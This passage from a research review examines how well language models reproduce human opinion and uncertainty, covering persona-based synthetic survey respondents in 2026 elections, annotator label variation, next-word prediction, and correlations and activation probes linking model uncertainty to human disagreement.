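The polls did better, but neither forecast was very accurate. Part of each error was a lean shared by all the races. Removing it, by subtracting the square of the average error from the square of the total error and taking the root, leaves an error of about 6 points for the synthetic respondents and 5 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference this small is weak evidence that polls are better at measuring differences between states. The polls' lean was part of a wider pattern. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage that year. Verasight used the 2024 results,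 from a better year for Republicans, which may have added to the lean of its personas.

The results for groups are more informative about the persona prompts. Verasight compared these results with the CNN Voter Poll and found that the synthetic respondents generally got the direction of differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A model that relies heavily on party loyalty would have the most trouble with these groups.

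*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on the 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. The personas had biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then worked through the questions about turnout and candidates in stages that imitated how people answer surveys. The personas favoured Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Personas with only demographic information had been less favourable to Democrats than the polling average, so the added detail moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far.

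Jonaitis and colleagues compared their estimate with polls rather than the final vote. The polls understated the Democrats' lead, so the error against the vote was probably somewhat smaller than 10 points. That error was still in the opposite direction from Verasight's, even though both teams simulated American voters in the same year. The teams used different personas and procedures for different races, so we cannot tell what caused the difference. But it suggests that a silicon sample's political lean depends on how researchers build it, as well as on any lean in the model.

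### Where synthetic answers do well

Silicon samples can be accurate on questions that pollsters ask often and that divide people by party. Morris, Leff and Enns, who also wrote Verasight's election report, tested a system called THESEUS in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

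Familiar questions are easier partly because a persona's party is a strong clue to its answer, and partly because the training text contains many published polls on the same question. A model trained on text reporting that about 90 per cent of a party's supporters approve of its president can reproduce this figure without having learned how those supporters reason. A company that wants the current approval rating could get it from the published polls. It would gain most from simulating answers to questions that nobody has asked, but the system did worst on those.

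When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. More simulated answers give a more precise estimate of what the model would say, but as Hou and Wang explain, the gap between the model and the population remains.

Models can predict a person's answers better when they have more information about that person. Hou and Wang describe an experiment by Park and colleagues (2026) with 1,052 American adults. When the model received only demographic information, it predicted 60.4 per cent of their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, an academic survey of American attitudes. It predicted 72.8 per cent when it also received interviews and earlier survey answers. Participants who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. The additional information therefore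 closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and the participants' own consistency.

This is good evidence that models can use detailed information about individuals, but weaker evidence that they already contain the views of demographic groups, because the researchers supplied much of the relevant information in the prompt. The researchers also had to interview every participant first, which removes much of the saving from using a model.

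### How to validate simulated respondents

Supporters of these methods generally propose testing them for a specific use. Hou and Wang distinguish accuracy on individual answers, overall percentages, relationships between answers, differences between groups, and statistical estimates with valid margins of error. A method that is accurate at one level may not be accurate at another. A company choosing between two advertisements may only need to know which is more popular, while a campaign planning its budget needs to know the size of the lead.

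Łajewska and colleagues show that even these two uses can require different simulators. They compared their personas with a simple baseline on questions from the General Social Survey and two Pew surveys. On the General Social Survey and Pew's questions about relationships and family, the baseline had a smaller total variation distance from the human answers than any of the three sets of personas. But on the General Social Survey, the baseline identified the most popular answer only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 67 to 77 per cent for the personas.

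A researcher relying on personas can also misidentify the more popular answer when the total variation distance between the personas' answers and people's is small. On one question, 53 per cent of people chose the first answer and 46 per cent the second, while the personas split 45 to 54, a distance of only 0.08.

A fair test must also withhold the answers from the model. If a participant's interview already contains an opinion equivalent to the one in the test question, the model only has to find it. Hou and Wang recommend holding back people, subjects and survey years according to how the researcher plans to use the model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, released a benchmark that compares models with simpler methods fitted to human data, so that companies can check a use in advance. But a model may do worse on new questions than a test on existing ones suggests.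 *Necessary for What?* points out that a person's earlier answers may be less informative about a new subject, so the model may depend more on demographic labels.

Researchers can also keep interviewing people and use the model to improve the estimate. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, studied this approach with surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. One form of the correction is

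estimate = human average + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for those interviewed)

Suppose 51 per cent of 500 randomly chosen people support a policy. The model predicts 60 per cent support among those 500 and 62 per cent in the whole population. The model is 9 points too high for the people interviewed, but only the 2-point difference between its predictions enters the formula. If λ is 1, the estimate is 53 per cent, and if λ is 0, it stays at 51 per cent. Researchers choose λ according to how well the predictions track people's answers.

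The benefit can be small. Hou and Wang report that in one of Krsteski and colleagues' tests, on what people eat, a tuned correction increased the effective sample size by about 14 per cent, so 500 interviews were about as informative as 570 would have been without it. With λ fixed at 1, the reported gains were negative, which means researchers would have got more precise results by ignoring the model. This approach is a defensible use of simulated answers, but it still requires a good sample of people.

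### What a failed persona prompt leaves open

When a persona prompt fails, the model's output distribution under that prompt and readout does not match the group's. This is enough to reject a company's claim that the percentages from that system represent the group. However, the model may still have information about the group that the prompt did not bring out.

Some evidence supports this second explanation. Meister and colleagues found that models came closer to human distributions when they stated the percentages than when they generated a series of 30 simulated answers. The models had the same training in both cases, so the simulated answers must have left out information that the models could use when asked directly. A researcher could check for this on each question by asking the model which of two groups is more supportive and then simulating answers from both. If the model orders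 the groups correctly when asked but reverses them in the simulation, the problem is at least partly elicitation. If it gets the order wrong both ways, it is more likely to lack the information, though a better prompt might still succeed.

Also, even if a model reproduced every group's answers perfectly, we would not fully know whose opinions it represents. It might have learned those answers from what the members wrote or from reports of polls about them. And when a user doesn't name a group, the model could still give only one group's answer, as in the example where w equals 1.

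## Tests on texts that human annotators label differently

Annotation projects give researchers a second kind of human distribution to compare with a model's probabilities. Several people label the same text, for instance as offensive or harmless, or as sarcastic or sincere. If seven out of ten call a post offensive, the human distribution is 70 per cent offensive and 30 per cent harmless. A model that classifies the post also gives each label a probability.

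An annotator and a model can judge a text on the same terms, which they can't do with a survey question about the respondent's own life. The drawback is that many annotated datasets have only three to five labels per text, whereas a national poll has thousands of respondents.

### From noise to information

Developers long treated disagreements between annotators as mistakes. They collected several labels for each text, kept the majority label and used it to train and test their models.

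Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether noise could explain the differences. In their task, natural language inference, people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fifty crowdworkers rated each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If the ratings differed only because of noise, they should have clustered around a single value. They did for most pairs, but for about 20 per cent, a second cluster contained more than a fifth of the ratings. Such clusters generally helped to predict ratings that the researchers had held back. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

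Extra context did not settle the disagreements either. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, then sentences, then a paragraph, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, so part of the increase could be noise.

For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items and released them as ChaosNLI, a dataset that many later studies use. About two thirds of the items came from two older datasets with five labels per item, and the researchers picked those on which only three of the five labels agreed. The most common new label differed from the original majority label on 25 per cent of the items from one dataset and 32 per cent from the other. In one item, the question is whether a woman sitting on a bench with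 headphones on is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said that this follows, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it might or might not be true.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon its current name, human label variation. The term covers differences that arise because a text is ambiguous, because people see it differently or because more than one label is correct. It excludes errors such as lapses of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different labels cannot all be right.

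### Two measures for a single text

If variation in readers' labels is information, the usual test of a model's confidence is misleading. A model whose probabilities exactly match the split in readers' labels looks underconfident when researchers score it against the majority label. To remove this apparent error, developers would have to push its probabilities towards 100 per cent, away from that split.

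Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, measured this effect on real data. They found that a hypothetical classifier that exactly reproduced the share of annotators who chose each label had an expected calibration error of 0.25 on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained on the task, had an error of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the classifier that matched the annotators exactly.

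They proposed comparing the model with people on each text separately, using two main measures. With f for the model's distribution and π for the human one, these are

distribution error = TVD(f, π)

entropy error = H(f) − H(π)

The first score is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of people's labels. The second is positive if the model's probabilities are more spread out than people's labels, and negative if they are less spread out. The third is how often the model ranks all the labels in the same order as people do.

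The table applies the two measures to four invented models and a post that readers split 80–20 between "offensive" and "harmless".

| Model's probabilities | Entropy error (bits) | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% offensive, 20% harmless | 0 | 0 |
| 20% offensive, 80% harmless | 0 | 0.60 |
| 99% offensive, 1% harmless | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| 50% offensive, 50% harmless | +0.28 | 0.30 |

The second model reverses the readers' judgement, but its entropy is the same as theirs, 0.72 bits, so the entropy error is zero. The distance also has a weakness, because it ranks the 99 per cent model above the 50 per cent one, although the 99 per cent model gives almost no sign that readers disagree. Someone using a model to find posts that need a second look might reasonably prefer the 50 per cent model.

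People can also change their labels without changing the labels' entropy. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people to judge whether a statement followed from a photograph's caption, and later asked the same five to judge it against the photograph itself. On 49 of the 225 statements, the labels changed but their entropy did not. On 27 of those 49, all five annotators agreed on one label the first time and a different one the second.

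The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about whether a correction has worked. When Baan and colleagues raised RoBERTa's temperature, its expected calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the annotators fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched them almost perfectly on fewer texts.

### How language models compare with annotators

The first results were poor. Nie and colleagues trained nine models on the older single-label data and tested them on ChaosNLI. On one of its three parts, all nine models' predictions were slightly further from the human distributions than a uniform distribution, which gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. This comparison favored the uniform distribution, because the researchers had chosen these items for annotators' disagreement over their labels. A second group of 100 annotators was much closer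 to the first group, at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.07, compared with at least 0.30 for the models.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) extended the comparison to larger models that follow instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, was further from the human distributions than the much smaller RoBERTa on all three parts of ChaosNLI. It was also overconfident, with an entropy below 0.1 on most items.

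Stable Vicuna matched the annotators best on the 100 items that divided them most, even though it performed close to chance on some of the tasks. Its distance from the annotators was 0.19, compared with 0.44 for text-davinci-003. Lee and colleagues called this match a coincidence, since Stable Vicuna was uncertain about most items. Models with flat distributions seemed to match divided groups in opinion surveys for the same reason.

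A similar check casts doubt on some newer results. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of annotators would apply a label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. For each task, the researchers picked out divisive texts, on which between a third and a half of the annotators had chosen the minority label. Always answering "50 per cent" would therefore give an error of at most 17 points on these texts. The models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and the prompting method. The models had not been told that the texts were divisive, which makes always answering 50 per cent a demanding baseline, but they still often failed to recognise a roughly even split.

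Ni and colleagues trained much smaller models on thousands of human labels, and these predicted the shares better on most of the tasks. The researchers also read 40 cases in which two versions of DeepSeek gave different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, the version trained to reason towards checkable answers treated annotators as if they would all apply the guidelines in the same way. The other version took into account how people's backgrounds might differ.

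Some of the difference between models' and annotators' labels does not come from disagreement among the annotators. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 Reddit comments to four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked each model 40 times which of 28 emotion labels applied. The models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data. Even on comments where every annotator had chosen the same emotion, the four models scored 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A model that misses a unanimous judgement has not learned how these annotators use the labels, and this also increases its divergence on comments that they label differently.

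The match between the models' answers and the annotators' varied widely by emotion. It was closest for gratitude and love, which people often express with obvious words, and weakest for approval and realisation, which depend more on context. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points.

Researchers can also compare a model with one more person instead of using distributions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this with 13 models and texts that three people had each coded. In the more reliable coding projects it examined, agreement with a held-out person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some fall is unavoidable, because if people split 60–40 on a text, even the best possible guess matches a randomly chosen person only 60 per cent of the time.

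### Human uncertainty as a training label

Pavlovic and Poesio asked in 2024 how human subjectivity affects model uncertainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio studied a simple case in which they could control the labels, using images of handwritten digits and small neural networks. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers turned the answers into a distribution, or "soft label".

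Half of the experiment used artificial images that blend two digits. Another model had generated a label distribution for each image, and the most common human answer differed from the model's most likely label on about a third of the images.

The researchers then trained identical networks on different labels and measured the KL divergence between their predictions and the human distributions. On blended images that people disagreed on, one network's divergence was 1.61 after training on the model-generated labels, 0.91 after training on the human majority label and 0.48 after training on the full human distribution. Correcting the top label accounts for the drop from 1.61 to 0.91, and keeping the disagreement accounts for the further drop to 0.48. Earlier studies had not separated these two effects.

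This is good evidence that human disagreement can affect a model's uncertainty, because only the labels differed between the networks. But it is weak evidence about language models. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for language, where ambiguity takes other forms. Misreading a blurred digit is also different from expressing an opinion.

### Predicting the next word

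People can also do the task a base model is trained on, reading the start of a passage and guessing the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared about 40 human guesses for each of 2,687 passage openings with words sampled from three models.

| Compared with people's guesses | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Other people's guesses | 0.42 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
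| ChatGPT | 0.76 |

GPT-2 and BLOOM are base models, and ChatGPT is post-trained. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring it level with people. The match was worst where many words could plausibly follow. The researchers suspect that training data rarely contains this variety, because most long openings occur only once in a corpus.

The first row shows how coarse the human figures are. Two groups of about 20 people, guessing from the same openings, are 0.42 apart. If 1 per cent of people would choose a certain word, a sample of 40 will miss it 67 per cent of the time, and a model that correctly gives the word a probability of 1 per cent will then seem wrong. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that this low resolution is one reason models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than human guesses do.

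Guessing a word is also a different activity from writing one. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who are guessing lean towards common words and words related to those they have just read. A base model learns from what writers wrote, so it could match the population of writers well and still differ from a group of readers guessing the next word.

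### What five annotators can show

The same sampling problem is more serious when each text has only five labels. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population would call a post offensive. The chance that five randomly chosen people all give the same label is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.168 + 0.002 = 0.17

So about one such post in six will look unanimous. In another 16 per cent of cases, at least three of the five annotators will call the post harmless, and the majority label will reflect what only a minority of people think.

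Small samples also make people look less divided than they are. If a population is split 70–30, the entropy of its labels is 0.88 bits, but the average entropy of five labels drawn from it is 0.71. A model that matched the population's split exactly would therefore seem too uncertain by 0.17 bits on average, and its average total variation distance from the five labels would also be 0.17. With 100 labels, that distance would fall to about 0.04.

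Real data shows the same problem. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, so the new annotators evidently disagreed on many of these items, though less than on the items chosen as divisive, where the average was 0.80.

Sampling noise matters less in training than in testing. A network learns from thousands of texts, and random errors in their labels partly cancel out, which may be why about six labels per image were enough for Pavlovic and colleagues to see a benefit. The errors don't cancel out this way when researchers test whether a model predicts the right share of annotators for each label on a single post. For such a test, researchers can collect many labels for fewer texts, or at least report how much one group of annotators' labels differ from another's, as Ilia and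 Aziz did.

### Telling error from disagreement

Careless mistakes can make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose five annotators would all agree about a post on reflection, but each presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. At least one label will be wrong on 23 per cent of such posts, but two or more will be wrong on only about 2 per cent. Ni and colleagues therefore counted a text as divisive only if it had at least two dissenting labels. This rule removes most slips, but also real minority views held by only one of the five annotators.

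A second crowd that gives the same distribution rules out a fluke in the first sample, but it doesn't rule out careless clicking, because two crowds that are careless at the same rate will produce the same false minority. Researchers can estimate that rate from items with an obvious answer. Nie and colleagues mixed such items into the task, and annotators' accuracy on them levelled off at about 92 per cent. On that evidence, the seven dissenters in the headphones example could all be slips, but a minority of 40 would be too large to explain that way.

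Annotators can also say how sure they are and why they chose a label. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, average confidence on a six-point scale was 5.4 when all five people agreed about a caption and 4.7 when they split three to two. People on both sides of a split were still fairly confident, which would be surprising if they were guessing. On statements where the pattern of disagreement changed between caption and photograph, 157 of 850 pairs of answers had the same label but a different reason, which could not be seen from the labels alone.

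Methods for removing bad annotators can also remove genuine disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski excluded 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's. This is a sensible way to catch someone who moves the slider at random, but it would also catch someone who consistently read the sentences in an unusual way. Nie and colleagues warned workers that an automatic system would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. The warning gave workers a reason to choose the label they expected others to choose, which would make annotators appear to agree more than they did.

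### Whom the annotators represent

Annotation projects, unlike polls, usually recruit whoever is available and qualified. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers lived in one of five English-speaking countries and had approval ratings of at least 98 per cent. More labels from the same marketplace would give a more precise estimate of these workers' views, but not one closer to the views of the general public.

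This may hardly matter for sentences about headphones, but it matters more for offensive language because, as Plank notes, annotators' demographic and cultural backgrounds can affect how they label a text. If an insult targets a group that makes up a fifth of the annotator pool, five annotators chosen at random will include nobody from that group 33 per cent of the time. When they include only one member, that person's label makes up a fifth of the distribution and represents the whole group.

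A dataset can have many labels from only a few people. If the same five annotators label 10,000 posts, the dataset has 50,000 labels but represents the views of five people. If a different five label each post, the dataset as a whole gives a better picture of the pool of annotators, but each post still has labels from only five people. Plank therefore urged researchers to release each annotator's labels separately and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators' backgrounds. Others can then check whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups that read the text differently or from variation within every group.

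## Whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people

A model whose answers match no group's opinions could still be most uncertain about the questions that divide people most. To test for this weaker relationship, researchers measure how divided people are on each question and how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, then calculate the correlation between the two measures across all the questions. Pavlovic and Poesio asked a similar question about the relationship between the variance in human opinions and model uncertainty.

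A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit can predict from the other. Because the coefficient does not depend on the overall level of either measure, the uncertainty of a model that is far too sure about everything can still correlate perfectly with human disagreement, provided the model is slightly less sure where people disagree more.

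Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and distance with two texts, to which 33 and 40 per cent of annotators give a certain label. A model that predicts 40 and 33 per cent is within 7 points both times but wrongly predicts more disagreement about the first text. A model that predicts 15 and 40 per cent misses the first figure by 18 points but gets the order right, so it does better on correlation and worse on distance.

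### Measuring a model's uncertainty

Suppose a model is asked a question with four options and gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 44, 24, 8 and 4 per cent. It gives another 12 per cent to "The" and 8 per cent to "I", which would begin longer replies. Researchers have measured the uncertainty in such a distribution in several ways.

| Measure | Tokens it covers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
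| Choice entropy | The four answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1 | 1.54 bits |
| Top-k entropy, with k = 3 | The three most probable tokens (A, B and "The"), rescaled | 1.41 bits |
| Vocabulary entropy | Every token | 2.15 bits |
| Top-p size, with p = 0.9 | The fewest tokens that together hold at least 90 per cent | 5 tokens |

Choice entropy is the only measure limited to the answer options. The other measures also rise when the model is unsure whether to reply with a letter or a sentence, which has nothing to do with the subject of the question. However, they can be used when there are no lettered options.

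### From 38 poll questions to 2,998

Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, began with 38 Pew survey questions, each with at least 5,079 respondents. They chose questions without a correct answer so that differences in knowledge would not affect the comparison. They compared the entropy of people's answers with eight measures of uncertainty in Llama and Mistral models.

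Top-k entropy with k set to 10 worked best, though less well in larger models. The researchers treated correlations of 0.3 or more as significant. With only 38 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.3 runs from about −0.02 to 0.57, so a result near that threshold could easily be due to chance.

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) later ran a much larger test in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They used 2,998 questions from the Roper Center, an archive of American opinion polls, and ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In every model, choice entropy, vocabulary entropy and all versions of top-k entropy each had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the entropy of people's answers. Top-p size correlated more weakly, and model size made no apparent difference.

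Each model was prompted to give the answer it most agreed with. Depending on the model, this answer matched people's most common answer on 27 to 43 per cent of the questions, compared with about 26.5 per cent expected from random guessing.

Moore and colleagues also compared how models and people ranked all the options, using the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and 0.5 on average for random ones. The ten models' averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.51, so their rankings matched people's little or no better than chance, even though the models seemed to distinguish the questions that divide people.

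### How the number of options can create a correlation

The number of answer options is a simpler possible explanation. The Roper questions had 3.77 options on average, but the number varied, and the highest possible entropy rises with it, from 1 bit for two options to 2 bits for four and 2.58 bits for six. The entropy formula in the 2025 paper does not adjust for this. Moore and colleagues removed refusals and rescaled people's remaining answers to add up to 100 per cent, but this does not correct for the number of options. The study of 38 Pew questions also used unadjusted entropy.

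To see how much this can matter, suppose a survey has equal numbers of questions with two, three, four and six options, for an average of 3.75. Among questions with the same number of options, people's entropy is 60 per cent of the maximum on half and 100 per cent on the other half. The model's entropy is split in the same way, but independently of people's.

| Number of options | Entropy at 60% of the maximum (bits) | Entropy at the maximum (bits) | Correlation between model and people |
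|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 2.58 | 0 |
| All questions together | | | 0.60 |

The model has no information about which questions divide people, but the overall correlation is 0.60 because both entropies tend to be higher when there are more options. A model that gave every option the same probability on every question would have a higher correlation, 0.78. Dividing each entropy by its maximum, log₂ n for n options, reduces the first correlation to zero. The second becomes undefined because the second model's adjusted entropy is always 1.

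The example shows that a correlation above 0.5 could arise without any knowledge of public opinion, but it does not prove that the number of options explains the 2025 result. The probability of a model's top token should also fall as the number of options rises, yet this measure did not correlate consistently with people's entropy. That counts against the number of options as the whole explanation. Researchers could settle this by calculating the correlation separately for questions with two options, three options and so on.

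The census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gives some reason to expect a much weaker relationship. The researchers did divide entropy by its maximum, and the entropy of the base models' answers hardly varied with the entropy of people's answers.

### Thirty models and four datasets

For *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Moore, Roberts and colleagues tested 15 base models and 15 versions of them trained to follow instructions, all with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets included people's answers. The fourth, a set of exam questions called MMLU, served only to check the models' calibration. This time the researchers used normalised entropy.

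| Dataset | Questions | People's answers | Correlation with models' uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coane | 421 on general knowledge | Older adults, four options | The clearest of the three, weak to moderate |
| CamChoice | 504 on reading comprehension | Four options | Present in some models only |
| ProtoQA | 8,724 on preferences and associations | About 89 respondents and five answers per question | Consistent but very weak |

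The number of options varied only in ProtoQA, where the correlation was very weak after the adjustment. That would be expected if option counts had produced much of the earlier result, but ProtoQA's questions are also different, resembling those on a television quiz show. One asks people to name something that might protect them from the sun at the beach, with options including sunscreen and an umbrella. Someone who says "sunscreen" does not disagree with someone who says "umbrella". Moore and colleagues did not repeat the Roper analysis with normalised entropy, so the strong correlation on poll questions remains unconfirmed.

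The Coane and CamChoice questions have correct answers, and people's answers are spread widely when many of them don't know the right one. A model may also be unsure about a fact that rarely appeared in its training data. A correlation on these questions may therefore mean only that the facts many people don't know are also rare in the training data. In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024), Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim found only weak correlations between models' uncertainty and the spread of students' answers to 451 questions from a university biopsychology course. The correlations varied with the type of question.

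As in the Roper study, larger models did no better. Instruction-tuned models correlated less well with people than their base versions did on nearly every measure. Instruction tuning can make a model more confident overall, but that alone would barely change a rank correlation, which depends on how the questions rank by uncertainty. The drop suggests that the tuning also changed which questions the models were most uncertain about.

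Two independent studies used a fixed set of labels for every text, which rules out the option-count problem, and they also found weak correlations. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that process both text and images. The median rank correlation between the models' entropy and the annotators' uncertainty was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. For the emotion labels that Inoshita and colleagues studied, the four general-purpose models scored between 0.20 and 0.24, while the RoBERTa model trained on human labels scored 0.47.

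These correlations probably understate the true ones, because entropy from only three to five annotators is a noisy measure of how much a population disagrees. But correlations this low would have little practical use. Suppose an organisation sends the half of its texts on which a model is most uncertain to extra annotators. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.235 means that about 58 per cent of those texts would be in the half that people disagree about most, compared with 50 per cent for a random selection. At 0.47, the figure would be about 66 per cent.

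### Response time as a sign of individual doubt

Moore and colleagues used the average time people took to answer each question in the Coane dataset to measure individual uncertainty, because the entropy of a group's answers does not show how unsure each person is. Psychologists have long treated slower responses as a sign of greater uncertainty, though people can also take longer to answer a question because it is wordy or hard to read.

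The models' uncertainty matched response times less consistently than it matched the entropy of people's answers. When the models and people answered the same questions without options, there was almost no correlation. Only Falcon 3 10B showed any, and that correlation disappeared when the researchers excluded the text the model generated after its answer.

The result does not show whether the relationship exists only in multiple-choice tests, because the question format and the human measure changed together. Response time was the only human measure available for free answers, and models had already matched it poorly on multiple-choice questions.

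The models' uncertainty about their free answers was, however, well calibrated. A model's uncertainty can therefore be useful even when it is unrelated to how long people hesitate over the same question.

### Reading human uncertainty from a model's activations

A model may contain information about human disagreement that does not affect the probabilities it gives to its answers. To look for this information, Moore and colleagues trained probes, which are simple statistical models that make predictions from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

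The researchers gave a model the multiple-choice questions from the Coane dataset and recorded the activations a₁, a₂, and so on at the last token of each prompt. For each layer, they then fitted a linear regression:

predicted human entropy = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The regression finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit people's entropy on the training questions. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researchers fit it on nine tenths of the questions and test it on the remaining tenth, then repeat this until they have tested every question once. Testing on separate questions matters because a layer has thousands of activations, each with its own weight, and there were only 421 questions, so a regression could fit the training questions perfectly and still predict poorly on others.

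In Gemma 2 9B, a probe's predictions from the best layer correlated with people's entropy at about 0.6, accounting for about 36 per cent of the variation. The best measure based on the model's output correlated at 0.32, accounting for 10 per cent. The same pattern appeared in the other models. Predictions of entropy generally improved from the middle layers onwards, whereas predictions of response time were weaker and stayed about the same across layers. Moore and colleagues suggest that models represent the uncertainty of groups differently from that of individuals.

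The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on examples of human entropy, while the output measures had no training, and because the figure of 0.6 comes from the best-performing layer. A fairer comparison would also train a regression on the output probabilities. It would also help to know how well the words of the question alone predict people's entropy. If older adults know more about geography than about pop music, a probe that detects the topic could predict their disagreement even if the model doesn't represent disagreement itself.

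*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on model activations to predict how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it. Both probes did better than predictions based on the problem's length or words. The activations held different information about the two kinds of difficulty, and the probe's estimates of difficulty for the model correlated less with human difficulty when the model reasoned for longer. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.88 between probe predictions and human difficulty ratings for math competition problems. These results are good evidence that activations contain information about how hard people find a task, including information that doesn't describe the model's own performance.

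A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with human disagreement and see whether the model spreads its answers more widely. Moore and colleagues propose this kind of intervention as future work.

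Entropy measures how divided people are but not which answers they favor. Neither a perfect probe for human entropy nor a correlation between a model's entropy and people's would therefore show that the model represents anyone's opinion. To look for opinions in the activations, researchers would have to train probes to predict the share of a named group that chose each answer, then test them on new questions. Even if the probes succeeded, the model's default answers might not match that group's.

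### What models and people mean by "probably"

People usually express uncertainty in words, and researchers have tested whether models understand these words as people do. These tests don't measure whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 expressions of uncertainty and described things participants could not check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets. The researchers then asked ten models the same questions.

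The researchers scored each response by the share of people who had given the same number. For example, if 20 per cent of people interpreted "likely" as 70 per cent, a response of 70 per cent would score 20. The average person scored 17.6 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, close to the maximum of 27.6, which a model would get by always giving the most common response. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. But a model can score highly without reproducing the variety in people's responses. Most models' responses varied less than people's did, so they had learned the typical meaning of a word better than the range of meanings people give it.

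The models' own knowledge also skewed their estimates of what the speaker believed. Belem and colleagues tested statements that were clearly true or false, and the models gave higher numbers for the true ones even though the speaker had used the same word. In a further test of 400 statements, the gap was 6 to 17 points for all but one model. People showed a much smaller bias in the original test.

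Newer models show a similar pattern. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a summary of 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the 11 probability expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37 per cent. Models and people were both uncertain about this word. The models varied more on it than on any other, and the earlier studies had found people split between interpretations near zero and near 50 per cent.

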